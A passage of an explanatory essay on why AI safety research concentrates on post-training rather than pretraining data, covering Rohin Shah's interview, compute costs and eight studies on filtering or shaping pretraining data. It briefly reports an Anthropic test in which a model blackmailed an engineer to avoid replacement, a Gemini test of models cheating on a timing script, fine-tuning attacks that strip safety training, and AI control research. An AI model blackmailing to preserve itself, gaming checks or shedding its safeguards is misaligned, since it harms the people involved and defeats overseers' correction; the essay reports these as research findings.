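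A company could also set a limit, say 15% misaligned answers, and choose the most capable mixture that stays under it.

| Rule | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Capability only, with a loss of up to 1 point allowed | Loses 4 points | Refuse |
| Both, with *w* = 0.1 | 3 − 4 = −1 | Refuse |
| Both, with *w* = 0.2 | 6 − 4 = +2 | Accept |
| No more than 15% misaligned answers | 10% with the change, 40% without | Accept |

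Only the rule changes from row to row; the trial result stays the same. Weighing both effects doesn't guarantee that the change is approved. Someone has to choose *w*, and if the pretraining team does, it may well choose a low number for the reasons above.

The decision also depends on whether the team measures safety before or after post-training. Suppose post-training reduces misaligned answers to 5% without the change and 3% with it. The benefit is then 2 percentage points instead of 30, and *w* would have to be more than 2 to justify the same loss. A data team could reasonably say that post-training already solves most of the problem. The safety researcher could reply that a model that starts out safer may hold up better under pressure that the tests don't cover. To settle that, they would need to post-train the models from both trial runs and then try hard to make them misbehave.

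Shah gave a reason why that comparison may be unreliable. He thinks a model's inclination to behave badly depends heavily on the details of post-training, where small changes can have big effects, so it can differ a lot between models. One pair of trial runs might therefore, by chance, show a large benefit or none.

Google does apply something like a limit before launch. Shah said that it tests each model for problems such as help with writing suicide notes or incitement to violence, and does not launch the model if the results are bad enough. The pretraining mixture is settled long before these tests, so the quickest remedy for a bad result is more post-training.

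### One set of weights and a hundred constraints

Shah attributes slow progress on safety mainly to the difficulty of making any change to a model, and very little to what his colleagues want. He was describing Gemini as a whole, but his explanation also applies to the data mixture.

Google has to produce a single set of model weights and run it on a single system. That one model must follow instructions, behave safely, speak many languages and have an architecture that allows fast replies. Shah guessed that there were about a hundred such requirements. They interact, so a change made to improve safety will have "random downstream knock-on effects" on other requirements. Every change therefore takes a long time, and Google can make only a few safety changes at once.

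When Wiblin suggested that this must make it hard to respond quickly to a new safety concern, Shah partly agreed. He said that Google mostly deals with problems after release by adjusting its deployment filters, which it can aim at particular prompts, but acknowledged that filters can't solve everything. This is one reason safety work tends to collect at the end of the process, and it would hold even if one team ran every stage.

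Shah advises people who want changes to model the company as apathetic. He doesn't think it literally is. DeepMind has paid for an AGI safety team since before he joined, which it didn't have to do. But a company with so many constraints, and where everyone is busy, looks much like an indifferent one from the outside. So outsiders should set out exactly what the company needs to do and show why it won't hurt anything else the company cares about.

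Having to show that a data change causes no harm anywhere is a heavy burden of proof. If a change has no effect on any of a hundred requirements, and the team tests each one separately with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of passing every test is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. On average, five tests would wrongly show harm. The true odds are better because real requirements overlap and teams use judgement, but the proposer will still nearly always have some bad-looking result to explain. People proposing a capability improvement face the same tests, but they have a gain to set against the bad results.

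Shah's account also suggests what kind of safety research is useful. The outside work he credited most was on AI control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it might be misaligned. Redwood Research, a non-profit, had shown how to evaluate control methods for both safety and usefulness, so that developers could choose between them. A proposal to change the data would likewise be more persuasive if its proponents measured any loss of usefulness as carefully as the gain in safety.

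Shah's own team has adapted. As Wiblin sums up the interview, recorded in December 2025, the team's main difficulty used to be working out the ideal change and is now getting an obviously useful one into a complicated organisation. Shah said he increasingly needed people who wanted to put the obvious thing into the product, which takes more software engineering and less research.

Asked whether his team could veto the training or release of a model, Shah said its role was advisory and that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, could overrule its recommendations. If Shah sees a problem, he takes it to his manager, Anca Dragan, who now co-leads Gemini post-training. If she agrees, she takes it further up. He disliked the question because it assumed that the team and the company were adversaries, which he thinks is an unhealthy way to run a company.

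Shah works for Google and gets on well with his superiors, so he is likely to describe the relationship favorably. He also raises proposals through the post-training leads. A proposal about pretraining data would have to go to different leads, and he did not describe how that works.

His explanation and the argument from incentives lead to different predictions. If interacting constraints are the main obstacle, a safety team with full control of the mixture would soon become cautious too, because it would have to deal with the knock-on effects. If incentives are the main obstacle, the same team would accept many more changes. Both probably matter, since the constraints explain why any change is difficult and the incentives help explain which changes people think are worth the effort.

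### Why reversed advice makes a data team cautious

Safety researchers first wanted to add alignment research to the pretraining data and later wanted to filter it out, which also gives a data team a good reason to be slow to approve changes.

A team that had followed the earlier advice in full would have trained models on detailed descriptions of the safeguards meant to contain them. Removing knowledge from a trained model is difficult, and developers often build later versions on the same base model. An error in the mixture can therefore last through several releases, whereas developers can fix an error in a filter outside the model by updating the filter.

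Trial runs would not have helped much either, because a model with 1 billion parameters can't evade its safeguards, whatever data it was trained on. When tests can't detect the harm, the data team must rely on the judgement of safety experts, and in this case that judgement changed within about three years.

But a team that ignores both pieces of advice is still making a choice about data, because it trains on whatever the web contains, including plenty of alignment research and a great deal of fiction about malicious AI. Nobody tested that mixture for its effect on alignment before it became the default. Data teams also often change their minds about capability data without concluding that they should stop changing it. The reversal is a better argument for making small changes first and keeping a version of the model without them than for leaving the mixture alone.

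### Responsible-AI staff who lack authority

Few researchers have studied how safety staff and pretraining staff deal with each other. The nearest evidence comes from interviews with responsible-AI staff, who work to make a company's AI products fair, accountable and safe for users.

Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021) interviewed 26 practitioners at 19 organisations for *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality*. The practitioners' responsible AI work usually started only after bad publicity or outside pressure. It was often unclear whose job the work was, so some of it never got done. Companies judged success by measures that didn't fit the work, and their discussions of fairness tended to rely on poorly informed claims about how much it would reduce performance. The practitioners wanted companies to build the work into ordinary product development, with clear responsibility and suitable measures.

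Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed about 25 technology workers, many of them responsible for bringing ethics into product development. They found a gap between the companies' stated policies and what the companies did. The staff struggled to get attention in organisations built around product launches, and to quantify ethical concerns where rewards depended on metrics. Frequent reorganisations broke up the working relationships they depended on. With little formal authority, they had to persuade people one at a time, often at some risk to their careers, and the risk was greater for people from marginalised groups.

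Both studies support the argument from incentives, since they describe people whose goals weren't included in the metrics their colleagues worked toward. The findings on launches also match Shah's experience. He said that companies try to keep launch schedules as short as possible, which pressures his team to test quickly, and that the team can push back only so far.

Shah is in a much better position than most people in these studies. He has a dedicated team, a manager with power over the product, and colleagues who expect him to raise problems. Some of the difference may arise because the two studies relied on the accounts of staff who wanted more influence, and people who had lost arguments may have been keener to take part. The product managers who turned them down might have said, as Shah does, that everyone was busy and the change would have broken something.

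The studies also apply less to pretraining than to finished products. Most of the interviews took place before large language models became the industry's main business, and they mainly concerned problems such as unfair treatment of particular groups. For these problems, a product team can often change one feature and see the result within weeks.

It takes longer to show that a change to pretraining data works, so the finding about reorganisations is especially relevant here. The proposer may need several rounds of trial runs and then has to wait for the next main run to begin. When OpenAI changed the leadership of its safety teams in July 2026, a researcher there who was partway through this process would have had to explain the proposal again to someone new.

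## Why safety researchers work mostly on post-training

If a company gave its safety staff full control of the pretraining data, they might still spend most of their time on post-training, because experiments there cost less and finish sooner. Safety researchers also tend to know post-training better, and may lack the computing power for anything else. The best-known method to come out of their field, reinforcement learning from human feedback, requires a pretrained model. Post-training may also work well enough that few of them see a reason to work on anything else.

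### Cost and speed

Tice and colleagues report that each of their 6.9-billion-parameter models took about 20,000 H100-hours to train. An H100-hour is one hour's use of an Nvidia H100, a processor that many AI developers use. At the Olmo 3 team's price of $2 per processor-hour, each model cost about $40,000, not counting staff or the writing of synthetic documents. The researchers reused an existing model as their baseline and pretrained three others, so pretraining for the study cost about $120,000.

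Fine-tuning the same model is far cheaper. Supervised fine-tuning covered about 4 billion tokens, compared with 550 billion for pretraining and midtraining together. If every token takes the same amount of compute, the fine-tuning took about 145 H100-hours, or $290.

| Stage | H100-hours | Cost at $2 an hour | Time on 8 processors | Time on 256 processors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining and midtraining | 20,000 | $40,000 | 104 days | 3.3 days |
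| Midtraining alone (estimate) | 1,800 | $3,600 | 9.5 days | 7 hours |
| Supervised fine-tuning (estimate) | 145 | $290 | 18 hours | 34 minutes |

The estimates are rough, since fine-tuning usually processes tokens less efficiently than pretraining. Even if fine-tuning cost ten times as much per token, the bill would be under $3,000. A researcher with a single eight-processor server could fine-tune a model overnight, while pretraining one would take more than three months.

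Researchers seldom get a method right on the first attempt, and each retry widens the cost gap. Thirty versions of a fine-tuning recipe would cost about $8,700, compared with $1.2 million for thirty pretraining runs. Checking a pretraining result is also expensive. The error bars that Tice and colleagues report come from asking each question in eight formats, so they show how much the answers depend on wording. To measure how much models trained on the same data differ by chance, the researchers would have to pretrain each model several times. Three copies of each of the four models would cost about $480,000.

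A large developer can easily afford $40,000, but a 6.9-billion-parameter model may be a poor guide to the one it sells. The experiment used 500 billion tokens of pretraining text, 1% to 10% of the amount Lambert gives as usual. Pretraining Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter model cost about $2 million, so a study with four models of that size would cost about $8 million.

Safety researchers who work on post-training can start from the full-size base model the company already has. They can try a method on the model that customers will use and, if it works, put it in the next release. Researchers who change the pretraining data have to extrapolate from small models and then wait for the next main run.

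Nick Joseph, who then ran pretraining at Anthropic, gave a similar account in a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours. His researchers started with cheap versions of an experiment and worked up to expensive ones, which took a day for a simple idea and could take months for a complicated one. He said that more processors did not always help, because researchers often had to understand one result before designing the next experiment. He named people and time as Anthropic's main bottlenecks, ahead of computing power and data.

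Joseph also discussed alignment in a later interview with Y Combinator, a start-up investor. According to Summify's *Anthropic Head of Pretraining on Scaling Laws, Compute, and the Future*, a machine-made summary, developers can iterate quickly on post-training methods, but alignment might be more robust if they build it into pretraining. The summary is weak evidence of his exact position, but if it is roughly right, he sees some value in safety work during pretraining, which he leads, and thinks the advantage of post-training is speed.

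Cost poorly explains some of what safety researchers do, because post-training can be expensive. The month-long reinforcement learning run for Olmo 3.1 that Lambert cites used about 150,000 processor-hours, or $300,000 at the same price, enough for seven of the 6.9-billion-parameter pretraining runs. If safety researchers chose methods only by cost, they would prefer supervised fine-tuning to reinforcement learning as strongly as they prefer it to pretraining.

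Safety staff at a large developer would not have to pay for their own pretraining runs either. The pretraining team already trains many small models to compare data mixtures, and testing those models for safety would take very little compute. Tice and colleagues' questionnaire has 4,174 questions, or about 33,000 prompts in eight formats. At perhaps 300 tokens each, the prompts total 10 million tokens, which one H100 could process in well under an hour. The smallest models might do no better than chance, and Tice and colleagues had to include multiple-choice questions in midtraining so that their own models would know the format. But where such a test is possible, the obstacle is access to the pretraining team's models, which does depend on how the company divides the work.

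An outside group has also paid for this kind of research. The group behind the study included researchers from Geodesic Research, the universities of Cambridge and Oxford, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. If they could afford four models, safety teams at the largest AI companies could afford many more. Those teams may have run similar experiments without publishing them.

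### Skills and computing power

Pretraining takes a lot of engineering. Joseph gave the example of a change to a model's architecture that takes an hour to think of, a week to code and a few days to analyse the results. The coding takes that long because the code has to work across a large cluster of processors. He guessed that 60% or 70% of his team were stronger in engineering than in research, and said he was keenest to hire more engineers. According to Summify's account of the later interview, processors fail, small software bugs can ruin months of training, and the team needs people who can trace a fault from the model down to the network.

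Researchers also avoid areas where the tools are bad. Joseph said he had often seen them drop a subject because the experiments were slow and painful to run, and move to one that seemed easier. Good tools could make the subject practical again for many people. A safety researcher who can fine-tune a model overnight but would need weeks to learn the pretraining system has a strong practical reason to keep working on post-training.

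Still, a lack of these skills is less of a barrier to changing the data than to most other pretraining work. Tice and colleagues point out that their method needs no change to the model's architecture or the training algorithm. A safety researcher has to produce good documents and design a test, and the pretraining team can train on the documents as it would on any other new source. So a safety team that lacks the engineering skill to do such an experiment alone should still be able to do one with the pretraining team.

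People also move between the two kinds of work. Joseph spent eight months on OpenAI's safety team, mostly studying models that write code. When most of the team's leaders left to found Anthropic, he followed them. He found that he was best at making training run faster, and later managed pretraining. He said many of Anthropic's staff had backgrounds in theoretical physics and had needed only months to learn the programming.

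Anthropic's safety researchers have also done research that the pretraining team needed. Before the launch of Claude 3 Opus, Joseph's team had several problems at once and nobody free for an important research project. During a company retreat, he asked Ethan Perez, one of the safety leads, for help, and Perez and most of his team worked on the project for two weeks. Joseph didn't describe the project, so it may have had nothing to do with data. It's also unclear from this episode whether the pretraining team would drop its own plans for a safety project.

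Pretraining research may also get easier for people without these skills. Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026) reports that Karpathy joined Anthropic's pretraining team in May to help start a group that uses Claude to speed up pretraining research. If Claude can do the week of coding needed to test an idea, safety researchers will need less help from engineers. However, the pretraining team will benefit first, and it already has many ideas of its own to test.

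A safety team might also lack computing power, and the best-known case is at OpenAI. In July 2023 the company announced its Superalignment team, led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who was then chief scientist. The team aimed to solve, within four years, the problem of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by that date, to be used over the four years. The wording left open how much the team would get in any one year. Because the amount was based on what OpenAI had in 2023, it would become a smaller share of the company's total as OpenAI bought more.

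Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved their team that month. Leike wrote on X that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune then reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had never kept the promise. They said the company's leaders repeatedly refused the team's requests for processors, although it was using far less than 20%. The sources were anonymous and may have been unhappy with the company, but Leike's public statement fits their account.

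The Superalignment team probably would not have moved into pretraining even if it had received everything it was promised. In its best-known paper, from December 2023, the team tested whether a weak supervisor can train a stronger model. It fine-tuned GPT-4 on answers from a model about as capable as the much older GPT-2, and GPT-4 often did better than the weaker model. Studying that question requires a capable model that already exists. The shortage of processors probably affected how much work the team did more than what kind.

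A safety team would need far less than 20% of a large company's computing power to study pretraining data on small models. One hundred H100s running for a year supply 876,000 GPU-hours, enough to train about 43 models of the size that Tice and colleagues trained. That is a small allocation for a company with tens of thousands of processors. Developers don't publish how much computing power their safety teams get now, so outsiders can't tell whether 100 H100s would be a small part of a team's allocation or most of it.

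### How safety research came to the end of the process

Safety researchers did much of the early work on reinforcement learning from human feedback. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Paul Christiano, Leike and Dario Amodei, published a method for training an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. They used about 900 human choices between pairs of short video clips to teach a simulated robot to backflip. People can recognise a good backflip more easily than they can write a formula for one, and the researchers hoped the same would be true of harder goals.

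*What just happened?*, an essay by a researcher who joined OpenAI in 2021, traces the path to ChatGPT. Christiano, Leike and Geoffrey Irving had each proposed ways for people to supervise AI systems whose work was too difficult to check directly. But they took up simpler engineering, applying human feedback to language models in a series of papers that led to InstructGPT in 2022. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

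This method belongs late in training because human comparisons are slow and expensive to collect. A developer can collect thousands of them, but pretraining needs trillions of tokens. The model also has to write sensible answers before anyone can compare them. Irving told the journalist Sebastian Mallaby that the team had struggled to make language models follow instructions and had then decided to make the models stronger.

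InstructGPT's success also affected careers, though this is an inference from the essay's account. Safety researchers had developed a method that made a product people wanted to use, so companies had good reason to employ them where they could keep improving it. Younger researchers who wanted to work on safety learned the methods that companies were hiring for.

By 2024, people defined safety work partly by its place after pretraining. Joseph told 80,000 Hours that making Claude "helpful, harmless, and honest" was the job of the teams that took over after his. On his blog, the software developer Willison (2024) quotes Anthropic's description of its "alignment finetuning process" as the part of training that comes after the initial model training. A newcomer who learned the subject from such descriptions would have assumed that alignment comes after pretraining.

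But many of the same people also worked on pretraining. Amodei led the training of GPT-3 on 10,000 processors, and according to the essay he justified building larger models partly by saying they would help alignment research. The journalist Karen Hao reports that he told her in 2019 that he wanted a language model strong enough for a real conversation about human values. The essay strongly criticizes this reasoning, arguing that it let people speed up AI development in the name of safety. These safety researchers had more influence over pretraining than most of their successors. They used it mainly to make models larger, and the essay describes no attempt to choose text that would make the models safer.

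The history explains why safety teams started in post-training better than it explains why they stay there. Old habits are weaker now. OpenAI has advertised jobs on a pretraining safety team, and alignment papers cover every stage of training. If habit were the main cause, safety work should spread to pretraining as researchers learn new skills and new staff arrive, without any change in who controls the data.

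### How well post-training works

In 2026 Google DeepMind's Language Model Interpretability team reported that most of Gemini's safety-related behaviour seems to come from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning and the other later steps appeared to add little. The team fine-tuned pretrained-only versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash on the usual Gemini mixture of examples, then compared them with the released versions.

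The team used four groups of tests:

- For alignment, it adapted Petri, a tool for probing models for bad behaviour, to pose dilemmas in a single prompt. Another AI model judged how often Gemini made the wrong decision and how often it seemed to know that it was in a test.
- For ordinary safety, it measured how often the models answered harmful requests, and how often they refused harmless requests that merely looked harmful.
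- To test for cheating, it asked the models to make a program run faster. A timing script that they were not allowed to edit measured the speed, and an AI judge counted how often they cheated.
- It also ran the models on 50,000 anonymised prompts from users of Google's free AI Studio service, and had AI judges look for various kinds of bad behaviour in the answers and the reasoning behind them.

The fine-tuned models and the released ones had "remarkably similar" scores across the tests, which the team had not expected. It concluded that supervised fine-tuning is a good stage for influencing Gemini's behaviour, and plans to work on it in future. This is direct evidence that researchers choose a stage because of a technical result. The team's stated reason did not involve who controlled the pretraining data.

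The team warned against applying the finding to other companies' models and noted that it might not hold for future versions of Gemini. Many of the problems the judges found in users' prompts were probably false alarms. The similar scores may have other explanations. For example, if both versions almost never answer a harmful request, that test can't show a difference between them. The fine-tuning examples might also include answers from earlier Gemini models that had been through the whole process, including reinforcement learning, and so could have passed on its effects.

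The experiment also doesn't show how much pretraining matters, because both versions of each model had the same pretraining. Measuring its effect would require giving the same fine-tuning to models pretrained on different data. Tice and colleagues did this with their small models and found that some of the difference from pretraining remained. Google's result is therefore a reason to choose supervised fine-tuning over reinforcement learning, but it gives little evidence about whether to choose supervised fine-tuning over pretraining.

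Christiano has said that ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had used supervised learning on good conversations instead of human feedback. *What just happened?* calls this hard to believe, given how strongly people preferred InstructGPT. Supervised fine-tuning does seem to be enough for safety behaviour, at least in Gemini.

Post-training can also improve capabilities quickly. According to a post from Interconnects, Lambert's newsletter, the Allen Institute raised its OLMoE model's average score on post-training tests from 35 to 48 without changing most of the pretraining. The post counts some late training on high-quality web text as post-training, so part of the gain may have come from what others would call midtraining. The post also suggests that larger base models can absorb more varied changes than smaller ones. If so, post-training gets more useful as models grow,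 while pretraining experiments get more expensive.

Anthropic traced one problem largely to pretraining but still fixed it at later stages. The problem was agentic misalignment, in which a model working as an agent takes harmful actions of its own accord. In one of the company's simulated tests, a model blackmailed an engineer to avoid being replaced. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* considers two explanations. Post-training might have rewarded such behaviour by accident, or the behaviour might have come from the pretrained model and survived because post-training did too little to discourage it. The company now thinks the second is largely right. Nearly all of its alignment training for Claude 4 consisted of ordinary chat.

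A safety researcher who can remove a fault with a small dataset has little reason to ask another team to change trillions of tokens of pretraining data, even if the fault began there. Anthropic reports that training on a small set of chat transcripts, in which the model advises a user on an ethical dilemma, reduced the rate of agentic misalignment in its tests to zero. The researchers found this surprising because the training examples were conversations, while the tests involved an agent using tools. They also added documents that resembled pretraining text, but only after the main pretraining run.

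A rate of zero on a test doesn't prove that the behaviour is gone, and these results came from the company's own tests. The comparison is also somewhat circular, because researchers have spent years improving post-training methods and much less time on pretraining ones. Post-training would therefore look better today even if the two had equal potential.

### Whether the effects of post-training last

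The main technical objection to relying on post-training is that its effects can be shallow. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues removed much of the safety training from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on 10 harmful examples through the company's public service, for less than 20 cents. Qi and others later found that safety training in the models they studied mostly changed the first few tokens of an answer. A model that began with a refusal would go on refusing, but if someone supplied the opening words of a compliant answer, it would often go on to comply.

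In 2025, Jiaming Ji and colleagues proposed a more general account, which they call alignment elasticity. When people train an aligned model further, even on unrelated material, it tends to return to the behaviour it learned in pretraining. In one set of experiments, Ji's team trained models to write positive film reviews or give safe answers, then trained them on the opposite. The trained behaviour declined quickly at first, then more slowly once the model was close to its pretrained behaviour. The effect was stronger in larger models and those with more pretraining data. Tice and colleagues cite alignment elasticity as a reason to work on pretraining.

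Their mathematical argument treats training as compression, since a model that predicts a text well can also store it in fewer bits. A model has limited capacity, so when it learns something new it has to compress the rest less well, and it gives up more on a small dataset than on a large one. Under simplifying assumptions, and for a small amount of further training, the relation is roughly:

loss of aligned behaviour ÷ loss of pretrained behaviour ≈ size of pretraining data ÷ size of alignment data

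The models of Tice and colleagues were pretrained on 550 billion tokens and fine-tuned on about 4 billion, a ratio of about 140. According to the theory, further training would weaken their fine-tuned behaviour about 140 times as fast as their pretrained behaviour. For the largest K2-Horizon model, the ratio is about 50. These numbers only illustrate the formula, because most fine-tuning text has nothing to do with safety and real models are more complicated than the theory. But they show why a developer might worry about relying on fine-tuning, which uses so little data.

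The same formula is less encouraging for pretraining when applied to the 1% of synthetic documents, because they contain only slightly more text than the fine-tuning data. If only the amount of text mattered, the documents' effects would be about as easy to undo as those of fine-tuning. They should last longer only if the model learns the documents as part of the much larger body of text around them, which the theory doesn't establish.

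Google's result is some evidence against a strong version of elasticity. The released Gemini models had a good deal more training after supervised fine-tuning, and on these tests they had not reverted towards base-model behaviour. But the later training probably included safety examples, which could have preserved the fine-tuned behaviour. Ji's team studied later training that works against the earlier training, which is closer to what an attacker would do. The objection therefore applies most to models whose parameters anyone can download and retrain. A company that keeps its model private can control nearly all of the later training if it checks what customers use for fine-tuning.

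Anthropic's *Persona selection model* could explain why post-training is both effective and fragile. It describes a pretrained model as able to play many characters, because it has learned to continue many kinds of text. Users talk to one of them, the Assistant, and post-training adjusts how that character answers. A small amount of fine-tuning can have a large effect because the model has already learned how a helpful and honest character would behave. The other characters remain in the model, which fits Rohin Shah's concern about malicious ones coming out later. If Anthropic is right, safety researchers who want to change those characters would have to work on the pretraining text.

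## Who has tested safety methods in pretraining

If the separation of teams steers safety staff at AI companies away from pretraining, outsiders should have done most of the published research on safety methods that change the pretraining data. Papers usually name their authors' employers, so anyone can check. This mostly holds in eight studies from 2023 to 2026, but companies also have reasons not to publish such research.

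### Eight studies

Three of the studies tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model. Chen, Tucker and colleagues removed documents about weapons from the pretraining data of models at Anthropic (*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, 2025). O'Brien, Casper and colleagues did the same for biological threats and released their models to the public (*Deep Ignorance*, 2025). Rathi and Radford removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject (*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, 2026).

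Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens because a dangerous passage may be only a few sentences long in an otherwise useful document. A classifier marked the medical tokens, and training then either ignored them when adjusting the model's parameters or replaced them with a blank. The largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text about as badly as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With a filter that removed whole documents, the model did about as badly as an unfiltered one trained with one-thirtieth of the computing power. Both filters worked better on larger models, which is encouraging because commercial models are larger still.

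The other five studies tried to change how a model behaves. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, used an automatic scorer to rate each sentence of the pretraining text and put a marker for good or bad in front of it. The model learned from both kinds of sentence, and was then given the good marker when generating text so that it would write the good kind. Its average toxicity score fell from 0.0141 to 0.0011, and adding the markers during pretraining worked better than adding them in fine-tuning afterwards.

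Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, rewrote harmful web pages as lessons or conversations that explain the harm, and turned the worst ones into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, varied when this material entered training. With ordinary text generation, the safest base models were those trained only on harmless text for the first 20% to 60% of training, with the rewritten material added after that. Models trained only on harmless text throughout were the least safe, which supports Sebastian Borgeaud's argument that a model has to encounter harmful material to avoid producing it.

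In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) inserted a verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" after about every hundred words of pretraining text so that the model would learn to check its own output. Tice and colleagues added pretraining documents about AI systems behaving well.

| Study | Authors' employers | Parameters | Main result | Known commercial use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak and colleagues | Sussex, New York and Northeastern universities, FAR AI, Anthropic | 124 million | Up to ten times less undesirable text | Similar markers in Google's PaLM 2 |
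| Maini and colleagues | Carnegie Mellon, DatologyAI, Gray Swan AI | 1.7 billion | Successful attacks fell from 38.8% to 8.4% | None known |
| Chen and colleagues | Anthropic | Undisclosed ("medium") | Score on weapons questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8% | Not stated |
| O'Brien and colleagues | EleutherAI, UK AI Security Institute, Oxford | 6.9 billion | Little knowledge of biological threats, even after much retraining | None known |
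| Tice and colleagues | Geodesic Research, Cambridge, Oxford, UK AI Security Institute | 6.9 billion | Misaligned answers fell from 45% to 9% | None known |
| Rathi and Radford | Anthropic, Stanford; Radford is independent | 61 million to 1.8 billion | Medical knowledge set back 7,000-fold in computing power | None known |
| Sam and colleagues | Carnegie Mellon, DatologyAI | 1.7 billion | Best starting point depends on how the model generates text | None known |
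| Li and colleagues | Tsinghua | 1.7 billion | Fewer successful attacks than on an ordinary model or on that of Maini and colleagues | None known |

The table is a sample that leaves out, for example, methods that change the training algorithm and older work on toxic text. None of the papers reports that a company adopted its method, although Chen and colleagues cite PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023, as another case of marking text during pretraining.

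The eight papers in the table also came from fewer than eight separate groups. The five people who wrote the study on timing had all worked on the earlier Carnegie Mellon paper. O'Brien co-wrote the Tice study, which used his unfiltered model as its baseline. Korbak contributed to *Deep Ignorance* after moving to the UK AI Security Institute. Ethan Perez co-wrote both Korbak's paper and Anthropic's. In total, about 50 people wrote the eight papers.

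### Anthropic's filter for weapons information

Chen and colleagues published their study on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog in August 2025. It lists eleven authors but not their teams. At least two, Jan Leike and Perez, are well-known safety researchers, and another, Mrinank Sharma, was first author of the paper that introduced the kind of classifier the study used. Some of the others may have worked on pretraining. Anthropic hasn't said who approved the training runs.

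The researchers wanted to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons while keeping ordinary science. They compared six classifiers for telling the two apart. The one that used the least compute looked for names on a list, and the one that used the most had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's commercial models, judge each document against written rules. They had no labelled documents to test the classifiers on, so they had Claude write some. Claude answered ordinary chemistry and biology questions to produce the harmless documents, and a version of it that doesn't refuse answered questions about weapons to produce the harmful ones.

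Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an F1 score of 0.96 on this test, and a much smaller model fine-tuned on labelled examples scored 0.94. F1 combines the share of harmful documents that a classifier catches with the share of its flags that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. Running Sonnet over the entire pretraining corpus would have cost too much, so the researchers used the small model. They also tried adding Sonnet's judgement to the small model's.

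The extra check made the filtering worse. The model pretrained on the doubly checked data did slightly better on weapons questions than one trained on unfiltered data. The researchers suspect that their test documents differed too much from real web pages. The classifier scores ranked Sonnet first and didn't reveal the problem, so choosing a filter depended on being able to pretrain models and compare them.

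For each comparison, the researchers pretrained a pair of models from scratch, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. They drew the filtered set from a larger pool so that both had the same number of documents. Then they gave the models multiple-choice questions about weapons-related knowledge from a public benchmark, WMDP. Each question has four options, so a model that guesses blindly gets 25%. The unfiltered model got 33.7% and the filtered one 30.8%. Anthropic's headline figure, a 33% reduction, counts only the part of each score above chance:

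- without the filter: 33.7 − 25 = 8.7 points above chance
- with the filter: 30.8 − 25 = 5.8 points above chance
- reduction: (8.7 − 5.8) ÷ 8.7 ≈ 33%

The figure is correct, and subtracting chance is a sensible way to measure knowledge. But the raw score fell by only 2.9 points, or about 9%. If a model knows some of the answers and guesses the rest, these scores imply it knew about 12% of the answers without the filter and 8% with it. The unfiltered model knew little about weapons, so the test doesn't show how well the filter would work on a model that knows a lot. Anthropic gives a margin of 0.4 points on each score. If the margins are independent standard errors, the true reduction after subtracting chance could plausibly be between about 22% and 44%.

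The researchers also tried several thresholds for removing documents, which gave different balances of safety and usefulness. Their headline figure of 33% comes from one at which scores on prose, code, maths, science and general knowledge did not drop significantly. Choosing the threshold after seeing the results probably makes the filter look a little better than it is. The researchers did not test whether someone could restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning, and listed that as future work.

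They also suggested filtering out research papers that describe how an AI system could deceive its developers or sabotage their work. Rohin Shah at Google DeepMind favours this too. So safety researchers at two competing companies have publicly supported this change to pretraining data, but neither company has said whether it made the change.

### Deep Ignorance

Filtering is more attractive for a model that anyone can download, because the developer can't monitor its use or stop people from retraining it. O'Brien and colleagues studied filtering for such models. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, a non-profit that builds and releases open models, had the original idea. O'Brien, also at EleutherAI, led the pretraining and filtering, and Stephen Casper of the UK AI Security Institute led the attacks on the finished models.

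Their filter had two stages. To prepare the first, an AI model extracted about 6,000 terms that indicate the subject from 24,453 scientific papers related to biological threats. A simple program then flagged every pretraining document that contained two or more of these terms, which was 8.42% of the total. In the second stage, a small classifier, ModernBERT, identified which of the flagged documents were actually about biological threats.

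The paper concentrates on two filtered models. For both, the researchers filtered the main pretraining data with the word list alone and removed everything it flagged, because they preferred to remove too much rather than too little. They used the second-stage classifier only on the midtraining data for one of the models, in what they called the weak filter. The classifier reduced the share of midtraining documents removed from 9.36% to 4.96%. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post about the paper, describes the weak filter as the best version. The strong filter, which used the word list alone throughout, suppressed the knowledge a little more but slightly lowered scores on general knowledge.

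The classifier used an estimated 0.83% of the computation needed to train a model, but the whole filtering run occupied a cluster of 80 H100s for about a day and a half. That is 2,880 GPU-hours, which would cost nearly $5,800 at $2 an hour, and about 14% of the 20,000 GPU-hours that Tice and colleagues needed to train a model of the same size. The two percentages probably differ because word matching runs on CPUs while the GPUs sit idle. Still, a developer only has to filter the data once and can then use it to train many models.

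The baseline model scored just over 50% on the biology part of WMDP. Some of that score didn't require knowing biology, since always choosing the longest answer would get 46%. The researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and measured the probability the models gave each answer without showing them the alternatives. On this harder test, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering barely changed their scores on unrelated subjects.

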